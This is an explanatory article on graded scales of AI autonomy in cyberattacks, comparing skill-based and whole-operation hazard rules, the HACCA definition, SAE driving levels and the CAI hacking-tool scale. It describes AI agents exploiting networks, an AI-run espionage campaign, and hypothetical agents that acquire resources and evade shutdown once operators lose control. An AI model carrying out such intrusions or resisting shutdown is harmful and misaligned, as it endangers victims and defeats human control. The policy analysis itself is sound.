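# Graded scales of AI autonomy in cyber operations

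## Skill or whole operation as the unit of cyber hazard

A graded scale of AI autonomy in cyber operations ranks AI systems by how much of a computer attack they can carry out without human direction. AI companies and lawmakers want extra safeguards to start when a system becomes dangerous in a hacker's hands, so they have to define what makes it dangerous. Some choose a single ability, such as writing code that breaks into a server, while others count only systems that can run a whole attack alone. A graded scale instead sets numbered levels from no help to a complete attack without people, loosely modeled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

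A *hazard unit* is the thing whose presence in an AI system triggers a rule or safeguard. It can be a single skill or the ability to carry out a complete attack. Both are normally treated as *binary*, meaning that a system either has the unit or lacks it. The choice between them determines which systems a developer restricts, because the same system can count as hazardous under one and harmless under the other.

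### The phases of an ordinary intrusion

An *end-to-end operation* is a whole cyberattack, from choosing a way in to reaching the goal. For example, a criminal gang might steal a retailer's customer records and then hold its computers to ransom. Such an operation has *phases*, and each phase draws on one or more *component skills*, the separate abilities an attacker needs.

The gang starts with reconnaissance. It scans the retailer's internet-facing machines and collects the names of staff, which takes skill at sifting public information. It rents servers and opens accounts to work from, which takes skill at building infrastructure that investigators can't easily trace. On one web server it finds software with a known flaw that the retailer never patched. Finding the flaw and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it, are separate component skills. The gang runs the exploit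 and gains access.

A foothold on one web server is worth little by itself. The gang installs a backdoor that survives a restart, and it hides its traces or switches off security software, which takes skill at evading detection. It steals passwords, maps the internal network and moves from machine to machine (lateral movement) until it has administrator rights. Then it picks out the valuable records, copies them to its own servers without setting off an alarm, and encrypts what remains. Throughout, it controls the compromised machines over a disguised channel.

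*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon, Ee and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collects industry averages for the faster parts of an operation. Attackers take about 48 minutes to get from the first machine to a second, and about 11 hours from the break-in to first try to access the system that controls accounts across the network. They take about three days to get data out and about four days to set off ransomware. Whole campaigns last months to years, and most of that time goes into planning, reconnaissance and exploit development.

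The standard catalogue of these moves is ATT&CK, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE (2026) describes it as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, based on real-world observation, that gives defenders a common language. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *ATT&CK Tactics*, a tactic is the attacker's reason for an action, such as wanting passwords. A technique is a way of getting them. MITRE lists the tactics as the columns of a table, from reconnaissance to impact, with the techniques underneath. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 edition has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in its main division, Enterprise, and adds techniques that involve AI and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

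Tactics correspond closely to the phases of an attack, as IBM's *MITRE ATT&CK framework* notes, but the match is not exact. Command and control, the disguised channel in the retailer's case, runs through most of the intrusion and has no single place in the sequence. The set of tactics also changes. There were 14 until April 2026, when MITRE split "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". Both problems affect any scale that grades an AI system by counting the phases it can handle.

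### One model, two verdicts

Anthropic's *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (2026) shows how widely assessments of cyber hazard can differ depending on whether they measure a single skill or a whole operation. Anthropic and its research partners tested the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for testing attacks. One range copied the network from the Equifax data breach, in which attackers exploited a published flaw that Equifax had not yet patched. With only ordinary, freely available tools, Sonnet 4.5 recognised the flaw at once and wrote a working exploit without looking anything up or revising its code.

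Sonnet 4.5 is hazardous under a rule that counts exploit writing. Without a custom toolkit, it extracted all the simulated personal data in two of five Equifax trials, while Claude Sonnet 3.5, a little over a year older, had failed all five. Sonnet 4.5 also made no progress on five of the nine networks without the toolkit. On this evidence, it would not count as hazardous under a rule that requires dependable end-to-end operations, but it would under a rule that requires one success on one network.

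The toolkit, Incalmo, converts a model's high-level instructions into specific commands. It is therefore part of the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and other agents to work with. In a test Anthropic had described earlier, none of six language models completed a multistage attack on any of ten networks without Incalmo. With it, models succeeded on nine of the ten. The models were the same both times, so an assessment of whole operations is partly an assessment of software that a third party can add later. Booz Allen, a consultancy, concludes that the real unit of cyber risk is the full system of model, harness, tools and autonomy. A firm that advises on cyber defence has reason to define risk broadly, but the Incalmo result supports it on this point. This support is limited because the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools specifically for the tested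 scenarios, and an attacker on a real network would need new ones.

Skills have a similar problem on a smaller scale. "Can write exploits" covers exploits for published flaws in old software and also for zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. A skill rule has to specify which kind it covers, and the Equifax result applies only to published flaws.

### The case for counting skills

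Testing for individual skills gives the earliest warning. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article that draws on the institute's report, cites tests by the AI security firm Irregular in which leading models scored near zero on expert-level attack challenges until mid-2025 and reached 60 per cent by late autumn. A developer that watched only for complete operations would have had little to act on in those months. Skills also matter when a person stays in charge. An experienced intruder who can run every other phase doesn't need an autonomous system. An AI that only develops exploits takes over a large piece of the slowest part of the job, which makes the intruder more dangerous even though people still make every decision. OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold partly follows this reasoning, since a model can reach it by developing working zero-day exploits against well-defended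 systems.

Rules based on skills burden defenders, who need the same skills as attackers. Kraprayoon and colleagues list companies such as XBOW and RunSybil that use AI agents for penetration testing, which involves attacking a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses before real attackers do. In Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. A skill rule would cover that laboratory as well as a ransomware gang. Exempting products meant for defence would leave a gap, because criminals and state hackers have repeatedly abused Cobalt Strike, a legitimate tool for testing defences.

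Counting a system's skills doesn't obviously help either. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) mapped a year of real AI-enabled attacks to ATT&CK. The patterns they found cast doubt on the common assumption that the risk an attacker poses can be judged from technical sophistication or the breadth of techniques used. Their evidence concerns people who misuse AI, so it applies only indirectly to models, but it is still a reason for caution about any rule that measures danger by counting ATT&CK techniques.

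### The case for counting whole operations

A shortage of skilled people often holds attackers back. Just Security cites Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment on Russian cyber operations in Ukraine, which became much less sophisticated within weeks of the invasion as prepared technical resources ran out and operators fell back on cruder methods. An AI that speeds up one phase doesn't remove the shortage, because someone still has to run the rest, but an AI that runs the whole operation does, and its owner can start as many copies as the computing budget allows. On this view, the whole operation is the right unit because it marks the point at which software replaces a team. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* argues that a general-purpose model with the right harness and ordinary security tools can already cover much of the workload of an advanced intrusion team. A measure that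 records only whether an AI can run a whole operation would miss this partial coverage.

The clearest binary unit of this kind is the "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" (HACCA), which Kraprayoon and colleagues defined in March 2026. A HACCA must be able to start and carry out sustained end-to-end attacks "without human supervision". It needs the offensive ability to run fully automated, multi-stage attacks on well-defended networks over weeks to years. To keep operating, it must also be able to set up infrastructure, acquire money and computing power, coordinate copies of itself and evade shutdown.

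They also set a minimum size, using a scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that sorts attacks by the resources behind them.

| Level | Typical operation | People, up to | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt over several days | 1 | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic effort over several weeks | 1 | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicate or insider threat | 10 | $1 million |
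| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state | 100 | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | $1 billion |

A HACCA must be capable of at least OC3 operations, which Kraprayoon and colleagues describe as the work of ten experienced hackers over several months with up to $1 million. They chose OC3 because they judged it to be the level where attacks stop being opportunistic and become campaigns that matter to states. Groups at this level have carried out attacks like the one on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021. Booz Allen reports that a leading model can now execute every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. If so, that model can run a whole operation, but it could still fall well short of the OC3 capability required of a HACCA.

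Kraprayoon and colleagues give a further reason for drawing the line at full autonomy. Because a HACCA needs no human help, it could keep acquiring resources and resisting shutdown if its operators lost control of it, and would then amount to a new attacker. A model that only writes exploits does not present this risk, however good the exploits are.

The wording is less settled on how little people may be involved. Besides "without human supervision", the report's abstract uses the phrase "meaningful human direction" for what is absent, as does the institute's summary, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*. For grading, *human direction* means a choice, approval or correction that the operation needs from a person in order to continue. Someone who watches an attack and never has to step in supervises it without directing it. The system carrying out that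 attack is a HACCA under the "direction" wording but not under the "supervision" wording.

Using whole operations as the unit of hazard avoids classing some defensive work as hazardous, since a tool that finds flaws and suggests patches never runs an attack. It still classes a thorough penetration test as hazardous, because the test is an attack from start to finish.

The larger objection is delay. Kraprayoon and colleagues point out that if a HACCA needs a baseline in every skill, it arrives only when the slowest skill does. They projected when AI would reach a *time horizon* of one month, or about 192 working hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an AI completes half the time. Starting from 6 hours 34 minutes for software engineering and doubling every seven months, they reached the end of 2028. Starting from 1 hour 20 minutes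 for cyber tasks and doubling every eight months, they reached the spring of 2030. They call this a sketch, and the dates may well be too late, because METR, the organisation behind the software figures, had already put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Even on a faster trend, a rule tied to the whole operation has no effect until AI reaches the baseline in the last skill, and attackers can use partial versions in the meantime.

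In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against roughly thirty targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. AI agents carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A rule based on skill would have covered the model long before the campaign, but the HACCA definition excludes the campaign because people still did the rest of the work.

### Grading by autonomy share

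A figure like "80 to 90 per cent" leads naturally to the third proposal, which is to grade autonomy. The *autonomy share* is the fraction of an operation that the AI performs without human direction. An *autonomy level* is a numbered step on a graded scale, assigned by a stated rule that usually uses something like that share. Some of the groundwork exists, because time horizons and the RAND levels are already graded. HACCA is binary only because its definition sets a single threshold on each. Whether grading improves on the binary units depends on how it handles two questions.

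The share of an operation that an AI performs may not put skills and whole operations on a single measure, because it records who directed the work and leaves out how hard the work was. An AI that only writes the exploit for a retailer's web server has performed a small share of the theft, and an AI that runs the entire theft has performed all of it. But an AI that finds a zero-day in software used by thousands of companies and then hands over to people also gets a low share, while one that carries out every routine phase against a single poorly maintained network gets a high one. Most security teams would worry more about the zero-day. The share also depends on whether one counts hours or phases. Preparation takes up most of a long campaign, so an AI that handles only reconnaissance and exploit development could account for most of the hours but very few of the phases.

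A rule also needs a *trigger*, the point on the measure at which a duty begins. A six-level scale offers more possible triggers than a yes-or-no test, so a developer could attach light duties to the lower levels and heavy ones near the top. Someone still has to choose and defend each point. A rule triggered only at full autonomy would miss the 2025 spying campaign, which also falls outside the HACCA definition. Lowering the trigger to half autonomy would cover that campaign, but also a penetration tester whose AI agent does most of the job while she approves each step that could break a client's server.

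## What the driving-automation levels measure

SAE International, a worldwide association of aerospace and vehicle engineers, published the six-level scale for cars in January 2014 as standard J3016. It took most of the scheme from the German Federal Highway Research Institute, whose 2013 levels stopped short of full automation, and added a top level. Smith (2014), a member of the committee responsible for the standard, introduced the 12-page first version in *SAE defines six levels of driving automation*. The current version, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has 41 pages, including several on common misreadings of the levels. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to the German standards institute DIN's project page, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

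### The task, the conditions and the fallback

The *dynamic driving task* is what a driver does from moment to moment to operate a vehicle in traffic. SAE lists six parts: steering, controlling speed, watching the road and recognising what is on it, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling to other road users. The list excludes strategic choices, meaning whether, when and where to travel. For example, someone who orders a driverless taxi to the airport makes the strategic choices but does none of the driving task.

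SAE counts only sustained performance. Automatic emergency braking intervenes only for a moment, so SAE keeps it outside the scale, and a car with only this feature is at Level 0. A car with only conventional cruise control is also at Level 0, because the system holds a speed without responding to other vehicles.

A system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as types of road, weather, speed, time of day and geography. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

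*Fallback* is the response when the system fails or reaches the edge of those conditions. A person may take over the driving, or either the person or the system may bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. SAE treats driving and fallback as separate abilities. A car can drive itself competently through a traffic jam and still have no reliable way to get off the road when a radar sensor fails.

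### The rule that separates each level

To find the level of a feature, one asks who does each of these things while the feature is switched on.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
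| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person on call | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, is Level 1 because it controls speed but not steering. A feature that controls both is Level 2. The driver of a Level 2 car may have little to do with their hands, but must still watch the road and correct the system when it errs.

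At Level 3 the system monitors the road, so the person can stop supervising but must respond to a *request to intervene*, an alert telling them to take over. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. A typical Level 3 feature drives in congested motorway traffic and hands back control when it meets a crash scene. At Level 4 the system always handles the fallback itself, so a passenger can safely sleep through an alert. Level 5 removes the limit on conditions. SAE defines "unlimited" as anywhere a typically skilled human driver could reasonably drive, so a Level 5 car may still pull over in a white-out.

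A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can have features at several levels. SAE describes a vehicle that has Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and that its owner can also drive with all of them switched off.

### Neither a percentage nor a danger rating

This procedure does not measure how much of the driving the system does. A Level 2 feature could steer and brake for an entire 300-mile motorway trip and remain Level 2 because a person was watching the road throughout, while a parking feature that covers 200 metres on its own can be Level 4. SAE rules out fractional levels such as 2.5 and rejects the description "partial Level 4" for a Level 3 feature that can stop itself safely in most situations but not all of them. These distinctions matter because the level defines the person's job, and if even one foreseeable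 situation requires someone on call, someone has to be on call for the whole trip.

SAE also says that the levels are nominal, meaning that the numbers are names and Level 4 isn't "better" than Level 3. Its example is the airport people mover. These driverless shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on fixed courses behind physical barriers, but a Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. The levels therefore don't rank technical achievement. SAE slightly overstates the point, though, because the levels do have an order in one respect. Each step up relieves the person of something, and SAE itself describes a "step-wise progression" from one level to the next.

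The levels also do not rate safety. SAE says that J3016 imposes no requirements and implies no judgement of how well a system performs. A feature that occasionally relies on a remote person for its fallback falls short of Level 4, but SAE warns against concluding that it is therefore unsafe. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is putting $5 million into a three-year partnership with an SAE affiliate to create a national performance standard for automated vehicles, which SAE never meant J3016 to provide.

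Manufacturers assign a feature's level based on what they designed it to do. SAE says that no complete set of tests could conclusively identify or verify the level. Meeting a road it can't handle doesn't make a Level 5 car Level 4. A Level 4 prototype with a safety driver on board is still Level 4, and a Level 3 user who falls asleep is still the person expected to take over when needed.

### Hacking, element by element

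In cyber operations, the counterpart of the driving task is the operation with its phases. SAE can list all six parts of driving because they recur on every trip, but an attack has no fixed list of parts. An intruder who buys a stolen password needs no exploit, and one who finds the valuable records on the first machine needs no lateral movement. Even the best catalogue of phases changes, as when MITRE split one tactic into two this year. "The system performs the entire task" therefore has a settled meaning for a car, but for an attack its meaning depends on which phases the scale lists.

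SAE's levels above 0 require sustained performance. By that logic, an AI that writes one exploit and stops would be at Level 0, even if the exploit opened thousands of networks. It resembles emergency braking, since it intervenes for a moment and leaves the operator in the same role as before. A faithful copy of the driving scale would therefore leave out exploit writing, which some people regard as the hazard.

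Choosing a destination in driving corresponds to choosing a victim and a goal in a cyber operation. SAE excludes destinations from the driving task, although it accepts that the software of a taxi or delivery fleet may select them in line with purposes that a dispatcher sets. A cyber scale that followed SAE would give its top level to an AI that a person had told to attack one retailer, as long as the AI did everything afterwards. But an AI that also picks its own victims worries people for separate reasons, and the HACCA definition covers starting attacks too. A scale's rules therefore have to state whether its levels include target selection, because the level number alone doesn't show this.

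The cyber counterpart of the operational design domain is *operating conditions*, the kinds of target, defence and tools for which someone claims a level. These matter at least as much in cyber operations as on the road. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results varied with the network and the toolkit, so anyone assigning it a level would have to specify both.

The comparison with driving fails because defenders respond to attackers. Rain makes driving harder, but not in response to the car. Defenders patch software, change passwords, plant decoys and cut off intruders they notice, so the attacker's presence changes the conditions. SAE expects Level 3 and Level 4 features to monitor their own limits and refuse to operate outside them, but an attacking AI often can't tell whether anyone is watching it, which is the condition that matters most. Level 5 has no obvious equivalent either. A typically skilled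 driver can manage almost any road, but no typical hacker can get into almost any network, and RAND's operational levels exist because attackers differ so much in what they can do. A cyber version of "all conditions" would be meaningful only if it named an attacker for comparison.

Fallback is the part of the driving scale that applies least well to hacking. A car can stop on the shoulder, but an AI that stops halfway through an intrusion may leave behind new accounts, running programs and unusual log entries, and withdrawing without a trace is a separate skill. A failed handover on the road can cause a crash that hurts passengers and strangers, while a failed handover in a hack usually leads to detection or a lost foothold, which hurts the attacker. The victim may benefit, unless the AI goes wrong while encrypting files or altering industrial controls and does more damage than its operator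 intended. The boundary between Level 3 and Level 4 therefore protects the public on the road, but in hacking it mostly describes how reliable the tool is for the criminal who uses it.

Time pressure also differs. The person on call in a Level 3 car has seconds to take over, while an intruder with a well-hidden backdoor can often wait until morning to answer the AI's question, unless defenders are closing in. Needing a human on call is less of a drawback for the attacker than for a car owner, so a cyber system that still needs one could be nearly as useful as one that doesn't.

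Level 4 cars can still need human help. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 vehicle can't get past some unexpected roadworks, and a person at a remote site sends it a new path. SAE calls this *remote assistance*, and the vehicle keeps its level because the system still does all of the driving. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium affiliated with SAE, published a best practice in August on preparing remote assistants for Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles. In the vocabulary of cyber scales, the new path is human direction, because the trip could not continue without it. A Level 4 car must be able to stop safely without help, but it may need help to finish the trip. Anyone who borrows "Level 4" for hacking therefore has to decide whether it means an AI that withdraws cleanly when it is stuck or one that finishes the job alone.

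The human roles in J3016 also depend on people wanting them to be clear. SAE's first stated purpose is to clarify the driver's role, and it expects manufacturers to explain a feature's limits to users, for instance in the owner's manual. An attacker may want nobody to be held responsible, and has good reason to hide how much people did or to blame the software. The developer of a general-purpose model usually never designed it to attack anything, so there is no design intent to base a level on. An assessor has to infer the level from tests or from the traces of real attacks, and SAE thinks that kind of inference can't be conclusive even for a car. Companies that build AI for authorised penetration testing are the exception, because they could state a level and its operating conditions much as a carmaker does.

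### One number for several functions

SAE concedes that J3016 merges two independent things, the division of roles between person and system and the conditions in which it applies, into a single set of levels for simplicity. An accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 therefore needs both the level and the operational design domain, a pair that SAE calls a *usage specification*. SAE's own magazine described the classification as "perpetually controversial" in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* (2021). The title refers to SAE's approach of keeping J3016 general, like a constitution, while other SAE groups write more detailed definitions consistent with it. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interview about the revision, also describes this approach. No comparable body writes such definitions for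 cyber operations, so a cyber scale has to include its own details.

Objections to single-number levels are older than J3016. In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed grading four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each can range from manual to fully automatic, so a system may be highly automated in one function and barely in another. In the theft from the retailer, for example, an AI might collect staff names, rank the possible ways in and run the attack, while a person chooses which way in to use. Its grades would be high, high, low and high. One overall level would hide that a person makes the decision the attack depends on.

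The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, went further in its 2012 report on autonomy in military systems. It recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy and adopt a framework based on how people and machines share decisions across the parts of a mission. It objected that levels draw attention to the machine, when what matters is the joint work of the machine and the people around it. This objection applies well to cyber operations, where the people may be a ten-person gang or a state agency.

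There is still a reasonable case for a single number. SAE wanted a shorthand that works across engineering, law and the press, and that helps lawmakers settle the scope of a rule. A profile of four grades gives a rule no obvious trigger until someone decides how to combine them. J3016 can use one number because duties pass to the car in a fixed order: steering and speed, then watching the road, then fallback. Hacking has no such order. One gang may use AI for reconnaissance and break in by hand, while another may buy its access from a broker and leave the rest to AI. Ranking both gangs on a single scale loses more information than ranking cars does.

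### From cars to AI agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted the driving scale to AI in general. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and they note that the field has no standard way to classify or measure degrees of autonomy. In their version, the *principal*, usually the person or group directing the AI, takes the driver's place.

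| Level | What the AI system does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 No autonomy | Acts only as the principal dictates | Dictates every action |
| A.1 Restricted | Conducts a single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2 Partial | Conducts a range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3 Intermediate | Performs the majority of tasks independently | Gives input on critical determinations |
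| A.4 High | Performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances | Keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold |
| A.5 Full | Performs all tasks | Has no oversight or control |

The levels are numbered like SAE's but defined differently. At SAE's Level 3 the system does the whole driving task and the person waits for an alert. At A.3 the AI does "the majority of tasks" and the person settles the critical ones. Applying A.3 therefore requires deciding what counts as a task, how many there are and which are critical, whereas SAE excluded such counting. A.4 differs more. When an SAE Level 4 car leaves its conditions, the car handles the fallback, whereas at A.4 the principal's oversight covers that case, much as a driver's does at SAE's Level 3. Among the A levels, only A.4 mentions limited circumstances, while SAE limits every level from 1 to 4. An AI agent at A.4 and a car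 at Level 4 have therefore met different requirements, even though the AI scale is derived from SAE's.

The levels also serve a different purpose. SAE's describe roles without making judgments, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want theirs to help decide how much oversight a system needs, so that a tool running a predefined workflow doesn't face the same demands as one acting independently. They argue that full autonomy is not a desirable goal unless the system's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are robustly aligned and significantly limited.

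The framework doesn't rely on the autonomy level alone. It also grades efficacy (the power to affect an environment), goal complexity and generality. Goal complexity runs from having no goal to generating one's own goals without limit. The framework suggests measuring it roughly by the length of the tasks a system can complete, relative to the effort those tasks take a person, which is the idea behind time horizons. Efficacy scores run from E.0 to E.5 and combine the strength of an AI's impact with the kind of environment it acts in. An AI with comprehensive control scores E.3 in a simulation, E.4 where it reaches the world only through human intermediaries, and E.5 where it acts on physical objects directly.

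Hacking fits this grid poorly. A cyber range is a simulation, and an AI controlling a real water plant would belong in the physical column. But none of the three environments describes an AI that copies a retailer's customer database, because it acts on a live system with no human in between and touches no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the grid as initial guidance that needs refinement, and a column for live digital systems would be an obvious addition. They also observe that the same underlying model can have a very different profile depending on its environment and tools, which is consistent with the Incalmo toolkit's effect on the models Anthropic tested.

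*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed ways of evaluating agents and found that the word "agent" still lacks a standard definition. It treats autonomy as one of five dimensions, alongside environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. OpenAI's definition stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's stresses that the model controls how it does the work. This difference would affect a grade. A program that runs a fixed sequence of attack steps without help makes almost no decisions, so it could rank near the top of a scale that counts tasks completed independently and near the bottom of one that counts decisions.

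## Scales that grade AI by the phases of an attack it handles

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, a roboticist at the Spanish security company Alias Robotics, adapted SAE's driving levels for hacking tools in two steps. In April 2025, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues presented Cybersecurity AI (CAI), the company's open-source software for building AI agents that test computer systems, in *CAI* (2025). They included a four-level scale, which they called the first classification of autonomy levels in cybersecurity. In June, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) added a level at each end to match SAE's six.

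The scale grades a system by which of four phases it performs by itself. Planning means working out how to test or secure a target, scanning means finding its vulnerabilities, exploiting means using them, and mitigating means applying countermeasures.

| Level | Name | Plan | Scan | Exploit | Mitigate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | No | No | No | No | Impossible in practice |
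| 1 | Manual | No | No | No | No | Metasploit |
| 2 | LLM-assisted | Yes | No | No | No | PentestGPT |
| 3 | Semi-automated | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | AutoPT, VulnBot |
| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | CAI |
| 5 | Autonomous | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None yet |

Level 0, which means working without any tools, is included only for completeness, since even typing a command requires a terminal. Mayoral-Vilches compares a tester who refuses all tools to a surgeon who refuses scalpels. At Level 1 a professional uses programs such as Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits, which carry out commands but never suggest the next one. At Level 2 a language model gives advice. PentestGPT, for example, proposes attack strategies and writes code, while the person supervises and carries out every action.

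A Level 3 system runs complete attack sequences in well-defined situations. AutoPT does this for websites and VulnBot for whole machines. People still handle unusual cases, check the findings and decide on fixes. A Level 4 system carries out a full security assessment, from the plan to suggested fixes, with minimal human intervention. A Level 5 system would do everything under all conditions without human involvement. Mayoral-Vilches knows of no such system and thinks ethical, legal and strategic problems may keep the level theoretical.

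One of CAI's published demonstrations illustrates the "yes" entries. A user told CAI to test a practice machine. CAI scanned the machine for open services and found that it could upload files without a password. It uploaded a small program that let it run commands, cracked a stored password, and used a misconfigured permission to take full control. Metasploit can perform some of these steps, but a person has to choose each one.

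### Automation and autonomy

Mayoral-Vilches built the scale to distinguish automation from autonomy, which he thinks security companies confuse. Automation means carrying out predefined tasks without human intervention, as a factory robot does when it repeats the same weld. Autonomy requires a system to adapt so it can pursue its goal in situations its designers didn't program it for. An old-fashioned web scanner crawls a site and flags whatever matches its list of known flaws, while an AI agent can decide which part of the site looks promising, write an exploit for it, and interpret the result. He worries that a customer who buys a scanner thinking it is an AI agent will stop monitoring it when it most needs oversight.

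*A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) also bases its four modes on this distinction. The modes run from manual through assisted and augmented to autonomous.

Mayoral-Vilches describes the step from automation to autonomy as a difference in kind, but he concludes that the two lie on a continuum. His table measures neither automation nor autonomy, because its columns record which phases a system performs, not how it performs them. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine using a built-in exploit, scans and exploits without human control, and it doesn't adapt to anything its author didn't foresee. He assigns scripted exploits to the lower levels, but none of those levels has a "yes" under scanning or exploiting.

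### XBOW and the people who checked its reports

Mayoral-Vilches's main example is XBOW, an AI system for penetration testing. In 2025 it reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report security flaws. *The Road to Top 1*, XBOW's own account, describes the system as "fully autonomous" and claims that it "requires no human input". It also discloses that the company's security team reviewed the nearly 1,060 reports before submission, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. Mayoral-Vilches argues that this review rules out full autonomy, because a person who can veto a result is a working part of the system. He adds that people also wrote XBOW's prompts, built its tools and designed the logic that guides its decisions.

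The argument about prompts and tools would rule out autonomy for every AI system, including a future Level 5, because people build them all. The argument about review is better, but it applies only to the last step. XBOW had already found and confirmed a flaw by the time anyone looked at the report. Its search could continue without human direction, although submitting the report required a person. The stated reason for that requirement was HackerOne's rules, which a criminal using the same software would not have to follow.

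Mayoral-Vilches thinks the reviewers also filtered out mistakes. XBOW's figures can't confirm this because they omit how many findings the staff held back before submission. Of the submitted reports, companies had resolved 130 and accepted another 303, while 208 duplicated earlier reports, 209 were merely informative and 36 did not apply. The reviewers couldn't have known about most of the duplicates, and XBOW attributes many of the informative reports to exclusions in particular companies' rules.

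The evidence of human involvement is stronger at the start of the process. XBOW's staff had to work out which targets each company allowed, and they used language models with "some manual curation" because the rules were often hard for software to read. One company removed XBOW from its programme for breaking a ban on automatic scanners. A scale may or may not count the human help in choosing targets, and little human help is documented between the start and end of the process.

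The two sides also disagree about *validators*, the automatic checks that XBOW runs on its own findings. If XBOW suspects that a website will run an attacker's script in a visitor's browser, a validator opens the page in a browser and checks whether the script runs. Mayoral-Vilches calls validators scripted tests that strengthen automation without proving autonomy. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* partly supports him, since it quotes XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt recommending fixed, non-AI checks over a language model's word. XBOW's account mentions both fixed checks and checks by a language model. But when a fixed check replaces a person who would otherwise have confirmed the flaw, it raises the autonomy share without making the system more adaptive.

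Both companies have a commercial interest in the label. Alias Robotics develops CAI, and *CAI Fluency*, an educational guide to the software (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025), lists XBOW among the closed-source alternatives to CAI. XBOW kept the label when it turned to selling pre-release software tests, and *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) still called XBOW "our autonomous AI pen-tester".

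### Where the four columns run out

The table's four yes-or-no columns allow sixteen combinations, but it uses only four. Levels 0 and 1 have identical rows, as do Levels 4 and 5, so only the descriptions separate them. Level 1 differs from Level 0 in the use of tools, and Level 5 differs from Level 4 in the range of conditions and the absence of people. The phases therefore decide the level only in the middle of the scale. No row fits an AI that only writes exploits, which is the skill that many developers and lawmakers worry about most.

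The mitigation column causes a bigger problem for anyone grading attackers, because fixing flaws is a defender's job. An AI that broke into the retailer, copied the customer database and encrypted the servers would have no reason to repair anything, so it would stay at Level 3. A tester's tool that broke into one machine and recommended a patch would reach Level 4. The recommendation is enough because the Level 4 description requires only suggested countermeasures, although the table defines mitigation as "applying countermeasures". The columns also include no attack phases after exploitation, so they leave out lateral movement, data theft and everything else an intruder does after gaining access. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues present the columns as a simplified version of the "kill chain", a common way of dividing an attack into ordered stages. They designed this version for security testing,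 where mitigation is the useful final step.

The rules on human involvement also conflict. Mayoral-Vilches writes that required human clicks put a system at Level 3 "at most" and that any veto point rules out Level 5, but he also writes that Level 4 systems "still require human oversight". These passages can be reconciled if oversight at Level 4 means that a human watches and can interrupt, but the system doesn't need approval to proceed. CAI partly fits that reading, since its user can stop it at any moment by pressing Ctrl+C.

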